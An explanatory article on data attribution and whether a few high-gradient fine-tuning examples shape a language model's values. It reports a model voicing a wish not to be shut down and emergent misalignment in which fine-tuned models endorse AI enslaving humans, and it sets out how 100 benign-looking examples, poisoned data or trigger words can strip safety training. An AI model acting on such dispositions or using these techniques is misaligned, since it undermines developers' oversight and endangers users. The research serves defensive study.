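# Do a small number of high-gradient examples disproportionately shape a model's learned values?

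## Gradients, influence and what counts as a learned value

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set these by pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and its weights shift so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) a little better. Predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and *Desired behaviors*, a paper on ethics in machine learning, attributes alignment problems to that difference. Developers therefore train the model further, on far less data, and this fine-tuning has a large effect on whether it tells the truth, refuses harmful requests or flatters its user. Dispositions like these are the model's learned values if they hold steady across situations. The term refers to behaviour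 that tests can detect and implies nothing about an inner life.

A few examples in a fine-tuning set can change a model's weights far more than the rest. Researchers disagree about whether those few determine the model's values or whether the values come from the many ordinary examples. The answer matters to anyone who cleans training data or worries that someone might sabotage it.

Fine-tuning takes three main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with written answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In preference training, they supply pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, called rollouts. A grader scores each rollout, and the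 update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. GRPO, a common version of reinforcement learning, scores each rollout relative to others for the same prompt, so a mediocre answer can get a positive score if the rest were worse.

### From an example to a change in the weights

All three forms start from the same calculation. For each example z, the training program computes a loss, ℓ(z, θ), a number that is high when a model with weights θ does badly on that example. It then computes the per-example gradient, ∇ℓ(z, θ), a list with one entry for every weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. A step against the gradient lowers the loss, so the gradient gives the direction and size of the change that this example alone would make to the weights. The gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries)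 is the gradient norm, which measures the size of that change but not its direction.

In practice the program averages the gradients of a batch of B examples and moves the weights by a small multiple of that average, the learning rate η:

θ_new = θ_old − (η / B) × [∇ℓ(z₁, θ_old) + … + ∇ℓ(z_B, θ_old)]

An outlier has more influence on the average gradient when the other gradients point in different directions. Suppose a batch has 16 gradients, 15 of length 1 and one of length 10. If the 15 point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a sum of length about 4, so the outlier mostly determines the direction of the step. If the 15 all point the same way, their sum has length 15, and together they influence the step more than the outlier does.

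Training software also limits the influence of outliers. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so a gradient ten times as long does not produce a step ten times as long. Many developers use batch clipping, which shrinks the batch's average gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. Per-example clipping, which is stricter and less common, applies the limit to each example's gradient before averaging.

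A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up a large share of the total. If per-example gradients in a fine-tuning set are heavy-tailed, a handful of examples could in principle account for much of the effect of fine-tuning. This possibility makes poisoned data, which someone plants to give a model a behaviour its developers do not want, more worrying.

### Four questions about one example

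The claim that an example "shaped" a model can mean four things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from switching between these meanings.

The size of an example's gradient takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on choosing a particular behaviour. A garbled answer, or one in a language that was rare in pretraining, may produce a huge gradient simply because the model gave it a low probability, even if the example has no bearing on honesty.

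Gradient similarity measures whether a step on an example moves the model towards the behaviour of interest. It compares the example's gradient with the gradient of the behaviour, usually by taking their dot product. The dot product of two gradients a and b is ‖a‖ × ‖b‖ × cos(a, b), the two norms times the cosine of the angle between them. A very large gradient therefore scores zero if it is at right angles to the behaviour's gradient. A small gradient in exactly the same direction gets a small positive score, and a thousand of those can add up to more than the score of any single outlier.

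An example is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour would weaken when developers removed the example and trained the model again. It is sufficient if the behaviour would still appear when they trained on that example alone, or on it and a few like it. When many examples are redundant, a small group of them can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose that 6,000 examples of bad advice all teach much the same thing. Training on any hundred of them might be enough to produce the behaviour, even though removing that hundred from the full set would change nothing.

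Only retraining can show whether the chosen examples are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers remove those examples, or keep only those, then train again and compare the resulting behaviour with what they get from a random choice of equal size. The random comparison is essential because removing any data also shortens training. Repeating the test is essential too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models for every filter, combining four initialisations with three orderings of the data.

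Retraining is feasible for a few groups of examples but not for thousands of individual ones. Dividing credit exactly among examples would require a training run for every possible subset of the data. Data attribution is the general name for methods that estimate each example's contribution without this retraining.

### The influence function

Influence functions, the most studied of these methods, come from robust statistics in the 1970s. An example's influence is the estimated change in a chosen behaviour if that example had slightly more or less weight in training. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) frames this as asking what would change if the dataset held one more copy of the example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method up to models with 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

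The derivation is short. Let f(θ) be a number that expresses the behaviour, and suppose that training has reached the weights with the lowest average loss. At that point the gradients of all the examples cancel exactly. Now give example z a small extra weight ε. The balance breaks, because an uncancelled push of ε∇ℓ(z, θ) is left over. The weights shift by some amount δ until the loss on the rest of the data pushes back equally hard, which happens when Hδ = −ε∇ℓ(z, θ). Here H is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight that records how steeply the average loss curves. Solving for δ and multiplying by the sensitivity of f to the weights gives

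influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

A positive value means that more weight on z would raise f. Multiplying the value by 1/N estimates the effect of adding one copy of z to a set of N examples, and multiplying it by −1/N estimates the effect of removing one.

The last factor is the per-example gradient from before, with both its size and its direction.

The middle factor, the inverse curvature, determines how far a given gradient moves the weights. The same gradient moves them less where the loss curves steeply, because a shift there quickly raises the loss on the other data. Suppose an example has a gradient of 10 along a direction with curvature 100, and a gradient of 1 along a direction with curvature 1. The weights shift by 0.1 in the first direction and by 1 in the second, so the smaller gradient moves them ten times as far. Gradient size alone can therefore also mislead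 for a reason separate from which directions affect the behaviour.

The first factor, ∇f, is the behaviour gradient, which is hard to define for values. The classical choice for f is the loss on one test answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, report from earlier work that this choice tends to find training examples that share generic concepts with the query and to miss the trait of interest. A judgement such as "this answer is harmful" also has no gradient of its own. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, describe a workaround: sample several answers to each prompt, have another model score them, and weight each answer's gradient by its score. Paulo and colleagues did this with ten answers per question, first subtracting the question's average score from each answer's score. Aligned and misaligned answers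 then count with opposite signs, and whatever they share, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

### Cheaper estimates

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. Nobody can store a matrix that large, let alone invert it, so every practical method approximates the curvature.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it replaces one giant table with two small ones that are easy to invert. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which keeps the directions K-FAC finds but re-estimates the strength of the curvature along each one from data.

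Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dropped the curvature altogether. Their method, TracIn, starts from a single training step. A step on example z changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(z, θ), and so lowers the loss on a test example by roughly η times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up these amounts over the training run gives the example's total contribution. The practical version uses only a few saved copies of the weights, or checkpoints:

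TracIn(z, test) = Σ over checkpoints t of η_t × ∇ℓ(test, θ_t) · ∇ℓ(z, θ_t)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that estimating influence only from checkpoints may be less accurate because it skips most of the training run. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), one advantage of using checkpoints is that two identical examples get the same score. Tracing every step almost always gives them different scores, because the model trained on them at different times.

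Many researchers use only the last checkpoint, and many replace the dot product with a cosine, which divides out both gradient norms. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats the usual reason for using a cosine, which is that some outlier examples have such large gradients that dot products overestimate their influence. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised their scores for the same reason, but 22% of the top-ranked training sentences in their factual tests were verbless fragments, such as a place name and a date. They attribute this to the extra weight that normalisation gives to a single mention in a very short text.

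The choice between a dot product and cosine similarity matters a good deal when studying outliers. A dot product can give an example a high score because its gradient is large, so if a few high-gradient examples top the ranking, that partly reflects the formula. Cosine similarity removes gradient size, so researchers can't use it to test whether size matters.

Self-influence uses the example's own gradient on both sides of the curvature term: ∇ℓ(z, θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ). Without the curvature term, this is the squared gradient norm. It measures the gradient's size, or how unusual the example is for the model, without reference to any behaviour. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) cites work in which self-influence helped identify influential samples, but a high score does not show what the example influences.

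### How far the estimates can be trusted

The derivation above assumed a model at the unique minimum of its loss. Language models don't meet this assumption, because developers stop training early, many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the curvature can even be negative. Grosse and colleagues accept this and reinterpret the influence score. In their account, it approximates the result of putting more weight on z while a penalty keeps the model's weights and outputs close to where they ended up. The score therefore measures local changes to the finished model. They expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, which is a serious gap if values form that way.

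*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough, even if the loss has more than one minimum. Unrolled differentiation calculates an example's effect by differentiating through every step of a real training run. The influence formula therefore has a better foundation than its original derivation suggests, but fine-tuning runs are often short, so the result may not apply to them.

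To test how much accuracy the shortcuts lose, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and correlated four methods' predictions with the results.

| Method | What it computes | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Splits the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each | 0.39 |
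| EK-FAC | Uses the final weights and approximate curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final weights, compressed gradients and a simpler curvature estimate | 0.18 |

The gap is very large, and most studies of values in larger models use methods from the lower half of the table or simpler ones. MAGIC requires control of the training run and far more computation. Quirke and colleagues did apply it to a 7-billion-weight model, but with a narrow target, knowledge relevant to biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

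Sindlinger and colleagues instead tested whether high-scoring examples contain the relevant grammatical pattern or fact. For grammar, they trained GPT-2-type models with and without all sentences that show a given pattern, confirmed that removing those sentences hurt the model, and then looked for them among the ten highest-scoring examples. The best results ranged from 86% of the top ten for one pattern ("there are few cars") down to 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For reflexives, plain keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the figure never passed 35%. Many of the misses were still indirectly relevant. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. The models were small, with one seed each, and the tests covered only grammar and facts. A value such as honesty is harder to isolate in the data, so I would be surprised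 if attribution did better there.

Vitel and Chhabra cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that several popular influence methods do poorly at detecting harmful data and hidden backdoors in language models. Vitel and Chhabra's own experiments suggest that part of the problem is avoidable. Influence scores depend on which layers the gradients come from, and averaging across layers lets a few large values dominate. Combining scores from the middle attention layers by rank instead of averaging them often worked better.

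Randomness is a separate problem, because two runs on identical data give different models if the initial weights or the order of the examples differ. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small image classifier twice, swapping only the order of two training images. The same image received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. They also describe a case where removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, so which example counts as more influential depends on whether one plans to train once or many times. Similarly, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found in a toy regression task that the example that most shifted the average prediction was not the one whose removal most changed the spread of predictions.

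Researchers usually estimate a group's influence by adding up its members' scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that these sums correlate well with the real effect of removing the group, even where the predicted amounts are far off, but its theory does not guarantee this in general. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains one way the sum fails. Two near-duplicates each score as highly influential, but adding both has roughly the effect of adding one, so the sum counts the same contribution twice. The paper adds a term for every pair of examples that measures how similarly the two affect the behaviour. The corrected estimate tracked the results of retraining substantially better on six combinations of dataset and small model.

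This is the most damaging of the three problems for the present question, because a list of the top 1% of examples may contain the same lesson fifty times. The sum of their scores would then exaggerate how much that 1% contributes. A ranking is a hypothesis about what retraining would show, and sometimes it is wrong. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing the top-scoring examples for a range of broad behaviours generally did no better than removing random ones.

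### Measuring values, and emergent misalignment

All of this requires measuring the behaviour as a number. The simplest measure is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. For broader dispositions, researchers write a set of open-ended questions, sample many answers to each, and have a second language model, the judge, score them. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, for instance, reports a harmful-response rate over 120 prompts with 100 answers each. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses scores for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Paulo and colleagues collected ten answers from each model to each of 44 questions, and counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored it below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

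Most of this work uses emergent misalignment as its test case, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data begins to behave harmfully in many other areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also said that AIs should enslave humans, and gave violent or illegal advice in response to harmless questions. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate rose to about 50% with the later GPT-4.1.

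Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Other groups have since produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless suggestions about extreme sports.

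These datasets are useful for attribution research because they are small enough to retrain on many times and researchers know where the bad behaviour came from. The behaviour also shows up far from the training topic, which makes it a better stand-in for a value than the habit of writing bad code. But the data are mostly synthetic, and often every example is bad. A commercial fine-tuning set mixes many sources and aims, so results may not carry over to it.

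Tests can also miss emergent misalignment. The models trained on insecure code still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models that Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misalignment. Refusal rates alone would therefore not have revealed which models were broadly misaligned. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* measures misalignment with eight questions, a GPT-4o judge and a filter for incoherent answers. Misalignment rose significantly when models had to answer the same questions in the style of computer code. Some models gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger word, so questions without that word would not have detected the problem.

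The meaning of "broad" is also debatable. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* added judges that check whether a misaligned answer merely repeats the training topic. For the extreme-sports model, 90% of misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport, but financially themed ones were common across all the paper's models, which it calls a weakness in current measurement. A commenter on the paper's post went further and argued that some of the results show misalignment does not easily cross domains. Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. A misalignment rate of 20% depends on the model, the question set and the judge, and a shift of a few points after removing some data could come from any of them.

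## The case that a few examples do most of the shaping

According to one view, a small minority of fine-tuning examples determines most of a model's learned values. One argument for this is that the loss formulas give some examples far larger gradients than others. Other evidence comes from measurements of training runs, estimates of examples' influence, and an experiment in which 100 harmless-looking examples undid much of a model's safety training.

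### Unequal gradients in supervised fine-tuning

Before producing a token, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If z_u is the model's score for token u, this loss equals log Σ_u exp(z_u) minus the correct token's score. Its derivative is p − 1 with respect to the correct token's score and p_v with respect to the score of any other token v, where p_v is that token's probability. A training step therefore raises the correct token's score and lowers the score of every alternative. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) points out that these alternatives include good paraphrases.

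Adding up the absolute values of these derivatives gives the gradient's size. (The usual norm behaves in much the same way, but the formula is less tidy.) The correct token contributes 1 − p. The other tokens contribute their probabilities, which also sum to 1 − p because all the probabilities together make 1. So

size of the gradient on the scores = 2(1 − p)

Unexpected tokens produce larger gradients. A token the model gave a probability of 0.01 produces a gradient of size 1.98 on the model's output scores, which is 99 times the size of the 0.02 gradient from a token it gave a probability of 0.99.

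Much of a fluent answer is easy to predict, so this inequality appears even within a single answer. Suppose the model gave 190 of an answer's 200 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other ten a probability of 0.01. Those ten tokens account for 19.8 of a total of 23.6, or 84%. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) makes a similar argument about high-entropy tokens, where the model spreads its probability over many candidates. It argues that these tokens tend to dominate the weight updates when fine-tuning data are scarce, and that they pull the model away from its pretrained behaviour.

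However, the formula also limits how large the gradient can get. A token with a probability of one in a million has a gradient of almost 2, barely more than a token at 0.01 and only twice that of a token at 0.5. The imbalance comes mainly from the many tokens with almost no gradient, and much less from the few with large ones.

The formula also describes only scores, while training changes weights. Liu and colleagues try to connect the two with a proof that the gradient on the weights has a norm of at least γ(1 − p), where γ measures how easily the weights can move the scores. They conclude that less probable tokens inevitably produce larger gradients on the weights. But the proof gives only a minimum for each token, so a well-predicted token can still have the larger gradient if its scores are very sensitive to the weights. The proof also assumes that the weights can move all the scores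 independently. That assumption usually fails under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original weights and trains small added matrices, because the frozen output layer restricts which combinations of scores can change. The link between surprise and gradient size is therefore a tendency that researchers have to check in practice.

### Unequal gradients in preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, called the reference model. DPO scores each answer by taking the logarithm of its probability under the current model and subtracting the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. To get the margin m, it subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and multiplies the result by a constant β. A large positive margin means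 training has already moved the model far towards the preferred answer.

The loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Differentiating it gives

∇ℓ = −σ(−m) × β × [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)]

where π is the probability the model gives to an answer. The bracket sets the direction of the change, and σ(−m) sets how much weight the pair gets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens this weight to an adaptive learning rate that all the tokens in both answers share. It is about 0.5 when the model can't tell the two answers apart, and close to 0 when the model already favours the preferred one.

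Suppose a model has learned to prefer honest answers to flattering ones, with a margin of 4. A correctly labelled pair gets a weight of σ(−4), or 0.018. If an annotator swaps the labels by mistake, the margin becomes −4 and the weight becomes σ(4), or 0.98, which is about 55 times as large.

DPO therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that contradict what the model has learned so far. Some of these will be valuable corrections, but others will be errors or sabotage. The effect takes time to develop because the model and the reference are identical at the start of training, so every margin is zero and every pair gets a weight of 0.5. A mislabelled pair becomes an outlier only after the model has learned from the correctly labelled pairs.

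A few mislabelled pairs can also limit the strength of a preference without reversing it, even when each has 55 times the weight of a correct pair. Suppose 18 of 1,000 pairs about the same preference are mislabelled. At a margin of 4, the 982 correct pairs have a combined weight of 982 × 0.018, or about 17.7. The 18 mislabelled pairs have a combined weight of 18 × 0.982, also about 17.7, in the opposite direction. The two cancel, and the margin stops growing. Fewer than 2% of the examples now supply half of the total weight, yet the model still clearly prefers honesty. The limit on that preference matters if a user later tries to argue the model out of it.

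Reinforcement learning adds another source of inequality, since some rollouts receive much larger scores than others.

### What researchers have measured

In both formulas, the weight of a single token or pair has an upper limit. Larger differences would have to come from the gradient's other factor, how sharply the scores respond to the model's parameters. Several recent studies report very heavy tails in fine-tuning.

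In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, on multiple-choice science questions. Halfway through training, they measured how far the gradient of each four-question batch lay from the average gradient over the whole training set. The histogram of these distances looked much like one from an artificial distribution with infinite variance, in which extreme values are so common that the sample variance doesn't converge as more samples are added. On average, the distances were larger when the weights were further from their final values.

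This comparison relies on the two histograms looking alike. With only 4,957 training questions, the variance at any one moment must be finite, so the comparison concerns the general shape. Still, a batch that lies very far from the mean must contain at least one question that lies at least as far from it, because an average can't be farther from the mean than its farthest member.

Quélennec, Hezbri and colleagues (2025), in *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning*, instead estimated the tail index α, which is 2 for a normal distribution and below 2 when the tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite. They fine-tuned three image-recognition networks on three tasks, and α stayed below 2 in every case. But they calculated α from a table with a row for each weight and a column for each training step, so α could be low because a few weights receive large gradients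 from every example, even if no example stands out.

Most of the literature on heavy-tailed gradients measures noise between batches or differences across weights, so it gives little direct evidence of how much each example contributes. *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping* (2025) reports that a small fraction of a language model's weights accounts for a disproportionate share of the gradient during pretraining. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies noise between batches while pretraining small GPT-2 models, but it also cites a plausible cause in the text itself. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so a few words are extremely common and a great many are rare. Rare words are hard to predict, and by the softmax formula they should produce large gradients.

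Evidence about individual tokens is more direct. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small student model on its own answers to maths problems, using a larger teacher model to assess every token. Their loss is half the square of the gap between the two models' log-probabilities, so the gradient on the logits has size 2 × |gap| × (1 − p), where p is the student's probability for the token. The gap has no upper limit, so gradients can be more extreme than in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The 5% of tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 54.1% of the summed gradient sizes, and the top 10% accounted for 74.6%. This concentration is very high, but summing sizes ignores gradients that cancel out, and a token with a large gradient may occur in an otherwise unremarkable answer.

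*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of whole examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each example that Steele tracked. Examples on which the annotators were badly split produced gradients about 3.9 times as large as those from examples on which they agreed, a substantial difference but far short of 99 or 55.

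Under LoRA, the loss on contested examples rose during training in all six models that Steele tested, even though these examples had larger gradients than the clean ones. Opposing gradients don't explain the rise, because the gradients of the two groups remained well aligned under LoRA, with a cosine of about 0.80. When Steele trained all the weights on the same data, the loss on contested examples fell. Steele's explanation is that LoRA's small matrices lack the capacity to fit both groups. These models were classifiers trained on a task unrelated to values, but the result still casts doubt on inferring an example's effect from its gradient norm.

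### Outliers that pull against each other

In a more sophisticated version of the view, outliers matter because they determine the course of training. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, made the best-known case for this, mostly with small image classifiers now far behind the state of the art. They tracked the loss on every training image and picked out the ones whose loss changed most from one step to the next. These images fell into pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but required the model to respond to it in opposite ways.

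Rosenfeld and Risteski's main example is blue sky. Most images with a bright blue background in their dataset show planes, but some show birds or other things. A training step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the planes and raises it by a similar amount on everything else with sky behind it. The two groups therefore have large gradients that point in opposite directions. The same conflict arises in text, where a colon is sometimes followed by "the" and sometimes by a new line. Rosenfeld and Risteski measured gradient norms for several of the pairs of image groups and found them consistently much larger than those of random training images.

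In their account, the network finds a compromise early in training in which the two groups' gradients balance. As it learns, its outputs become more sensitive to the feature, so a small change in the weights has a large effect on both groups. The weights begin to overshoot the compromise, first to one side and then to the other, and the loss on each group swings by growing amounts. Most images have no sky in them, so the average loss hardly changes at first, but eventually the swings become large enough to make it spike. After that, the network either relies less on the feature or jumps to a quite different setting of its weights.

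If language models behave like this during fine-tuning, a few conflicting examples could affect which features a model relies on, including those that determine whether it refuses. A safety dataset might contain a threat to kill someone, which the model should not assist with, and a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, which it should answer. A model that relies on the word "kill" would get large, opposing gradients from these two examples until it learned a better distinction.

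That example is hypothetical, and going from image classifiers to refusals is a big step. Rosenfeld and Risteski observed the same alternating pattern in transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict text. However, most of their experiments used the entire dataset to compute each step, and they grouped the outliers by eye. They also say that progress on the rest of the task continues somewhat independently of the swings.

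Opposing signals also complicate simple counts of influential examples. Two groups of outliers can have the largest gradients in the dataset and still nearly cancel each other out. Removing both groups might change little about what the model finally learns, whereas removing only one would let the other dominate. A developer who deletes examples simply because their gradients are large could upset a useful balance.

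### How concentrated influence is

Gradient norms don't show which examples affect a given behaviour, so a better argument for concentration would use influence. The figure researchers usually have in mind comes from a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues. Using a model with 22 billion parameters, they estimated how much each of several million pretraining sequences had raised the probability of various answers, then added up the positive scores for each answer. The top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total, depending on the answer.

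They also examined the top 500 of more than 5 million sequences in their 52-billion-parameter model. For most answers, the scores of these sequences followed a power law, meaning that very large values become rare only slowly. In three cases, the fitted curve had an infinite standard deviation. In one of these, the model expressed a wish not to be shut down, which is close to what people mean by a learned value.

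Grosse and colleagues call the 1% figure a very crude measure and suspect that it understates the concentration. It leaves out negative scores, so many small positive influences count in full even where negative ones would largely cancel them, which inflates the share of the ordinary sequences. Near-duplicates bias the figure the other way, because each can get a high score for the same contribution. Top-scoring sequences that owed nearly all their score to a handful of tokens also often looked irrelevant to the answer, and Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether this was an error in the method or a real effect.

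In a scan of 5 million sequences, even 1% is 50,000 sequences, which is not a small number of examples. For the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no sequence scored above 1, the level at which one extra copy would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A full answer contains far more information than any one of these sequences could account for, so they conclude that the model learned these answers from many sequences together. Anthropic summarizes the research by saying that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence, but that the influence is still diffuse.

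There are two more reasons this result doesn't establish the claim about fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues studied pretraining data, and they say their analysis concerns how an answer became part of the model's initial repertoire, before fine-tuning made it more or less likely. They also ranked the sequences separately for each answer. The top 1% for one answer may not overlap with the top 1% for another, so even if a small fraction of sequences has most of the influence on each answer, almost every sequence could still be important for some answer.

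### A hundred harmless-looking examples

The most striking evidence for this view comes from an experiment on safety training in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024). The researchers took two public datasets of everyday instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, and removed anything overtly harmful. From each, they selected the 100 examples most similar to a few known harmful ones, measuring similarity by either the model's internal activations or gradients. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open model from Meta with extensive safety training. They fine-tuned it on those 100 examples alone, then gave it 520 harmful requests and used a second model to judge whether the fine-tuned model fully complied.

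Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of the requests. Afterwards, its compliance rates, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by internal activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The entire dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave a rate of 65.8%. Yet their content was mundane, and a large share consisted of lists, bullet points and maths questions. The examples chosen with the 7-billion-parameter model also weakened the safety of a larger model in the same family. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that outliers within harmless datasets can disproportionately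 damage a model's safety.

This is good evidence that a small group of examples can be enough to change a disposition. The comparison with 100 random examples is fair because the training was otherwise the same, and the gap on Alpaca is far larger than the variation between runs. The result is also consistent with the concern that an attacker would need only a small amount of poisoned data.

People often read more into the experiment than it shows. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that a small subset of the data appears to drive the loss of safety. Establishing that would require training on Alpaca without the chosen examples and checking whether the model stayed safe. The bottom row of the table gives some reason for doubt. The full Alpaca dataset contains the most damaging examples, yet training on it produced half the compliance rate of training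 on those examples alone. That may be partly because the model saw the small sets five times and the full dataset once. But it also suggests that the other examples dilute the effect of the chosen few, which would make the chosen few less important in ordinary fine-tuning.

The chosen 100 may not be very special either. When He and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples only by how closely their gradients matched the harmful ones, the top 100 led to a compliance rate of 46.6%. The bottom 100, which should have been the safest, led to 53.1%. The ranking worked only when they also considered how far each example's gradient was from those of safe refusals, which brought the rate for the bottom 100 down to 3.8%. So two separate groups at opposite ends of a ranking could each seriously harm the model's safety, and many other groups probably could too.

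### Large gradients for trivial reasons

An example's gradient may be large for reasons unrelated to values. Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the tokens of reference answers into core tokens, which carry the reasoning, and trivial ones, which the writer could have phrased differently. Trivial tokens made up most of the low-probability range, where the softmax formula gives the largest gradients. When they trained only on tokens above a probability threshold, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on five tests of reasoning and instruction-following was 52.3%, compared with 41.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B the gain was under one point. In the Qwen models, a minority of surprising tokens therefore had a large effect, but the models mostly learned wording from them and scored lower as a result.

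Shao and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They gave unlikely tokens extra weight, and their 1.7-billion-parameter student improved on several maths tests, although a larger student got worse on one of them. The settings differ in why a token is unlikely, and gradient size doesn't distinguish between the reasons. In distillation, the student itself made an unusual choice, which the teacher can approve or reject. In supervised fine-tuning, a token may be unlikely only because the writer of the reference answer picked one phrase out of many.

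Short answers raise the same problem for whole examples. Attribution methods often average the gradient over an answer's tokens, and in a long answer many of those gradients cancel. If each token's gradient has length 1 and they all point in unrelated directions, the average over 100 tokens has a length of about 0.1, while a one-word answer keeps its full length of 1. The one-word answer looks ten times as important, regardless of its content. Short answers are also less predictable per token, because the first few words of a reply are usually the hardest to guess and a short reply has little else. He and colleagues found that their method favoured short examples and gave results that made no intuitive sense until they rescaled all the gradients to the same length.

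An example with a large average gradient may still have little effect on training. Many programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead of within each answer first. Consider a batch with 15 answers of 200 tokens and one answer of two tokens. The short answer supplies two of 3,002 tokens, less than a tenth of a percent, so it contributes very little to the update even though its average gradient is large. Anyone who ranks examples by gradient norm needs to use the same averaging as the training run.

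A defender of the view can reply that short answers sometimes matter for good reasons. Whether a model refuses or complies often becomes clear in its first few words. He et al. found that gradients from the first ten tokens of an answer were more informative than gradients from the whole answer, and a very short answer contains only those tokens. An example that changes how replies begin could therefore have a real and broad effect on refusals, even if its content is trivial.

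This reply is plausible for refusals but weaker for honesty or flattery, which depend on what the model says later in the answer. The result of He and colleagues survives the objection about short answers, but it does so because they removed gradient size from their comparison, so their hundred examples stood out for the direction of their gradients rather than their size.

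## The case that values are spread across the data

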